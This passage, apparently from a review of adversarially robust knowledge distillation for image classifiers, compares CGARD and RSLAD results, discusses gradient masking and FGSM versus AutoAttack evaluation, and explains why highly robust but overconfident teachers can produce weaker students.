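The best students come within 2 to 4 points of a much larger teacher. Compared with plain training on PGD images, CGARD adds 4.4 points for ResNet-18 and 5.8 for MobileNet-V2. Some of this gain doesn't require a teacher, since squeeze training alone matches ARD on ResNet-18. CGARD leads the next-best student in the full comparison by only 0.44 and 0.58 points. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, and the random start alone can cause differences of that size.

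Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain these scores. The CGARD-trained ResNet-18 scored 56.47% on PGD images made using its own gradient and 66% to 67% on images made using three other robust networks. Without masking, a model is expected to score lower on images made using its own gradient.

FGSM barely showed one of the larger differences in these experiments, so a one-step test can hide a real improvement as well as show a false one. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with a simpler version of CGARD that finds the two altered images one after the other instead of together. Under FGSM, the simpler version scored 60.97% and the full version 61.12%, a gap of 0.15 points. Under AutoAttack, they scored 51.01% and 52.46%, a gap of 1.45 points.

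A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students from four networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The last column shows how far each student's PGD accuracy on test images fell from its peak by the end of training.

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Fall from peak, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |
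| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |

The least robust of the four teachers produced the best student, and the leaderboard's top network produced one of the worst. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) divides these networks into good and bad teachers in the same way. The WideResNet-28-10 produced a student almost 10 points worse than the larger WideResNet-70-16 did. This result doesn't fit the usual explanation, that a small student can't imitate a much larger network.

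Lee and Chung blame overconfidence instead. The two poor teachers remain almost certain of the correct class even on images that fool the student, so their probabilities add little to the plain label, and the student overfits to the attacks on its training images. To test this, Lee and Chung took a good teacher, the WideResNet-70-16, and mixed the true labels into its outputs. As they increased the proportion of true labels, the student's predictions under attack varied steadily more from one training set to another, which supports their explanation. Their own method gives less weight to training images when the attack made against the student has no effect on the teacher, and they report that it improves on earlier methods under AutoAttack.
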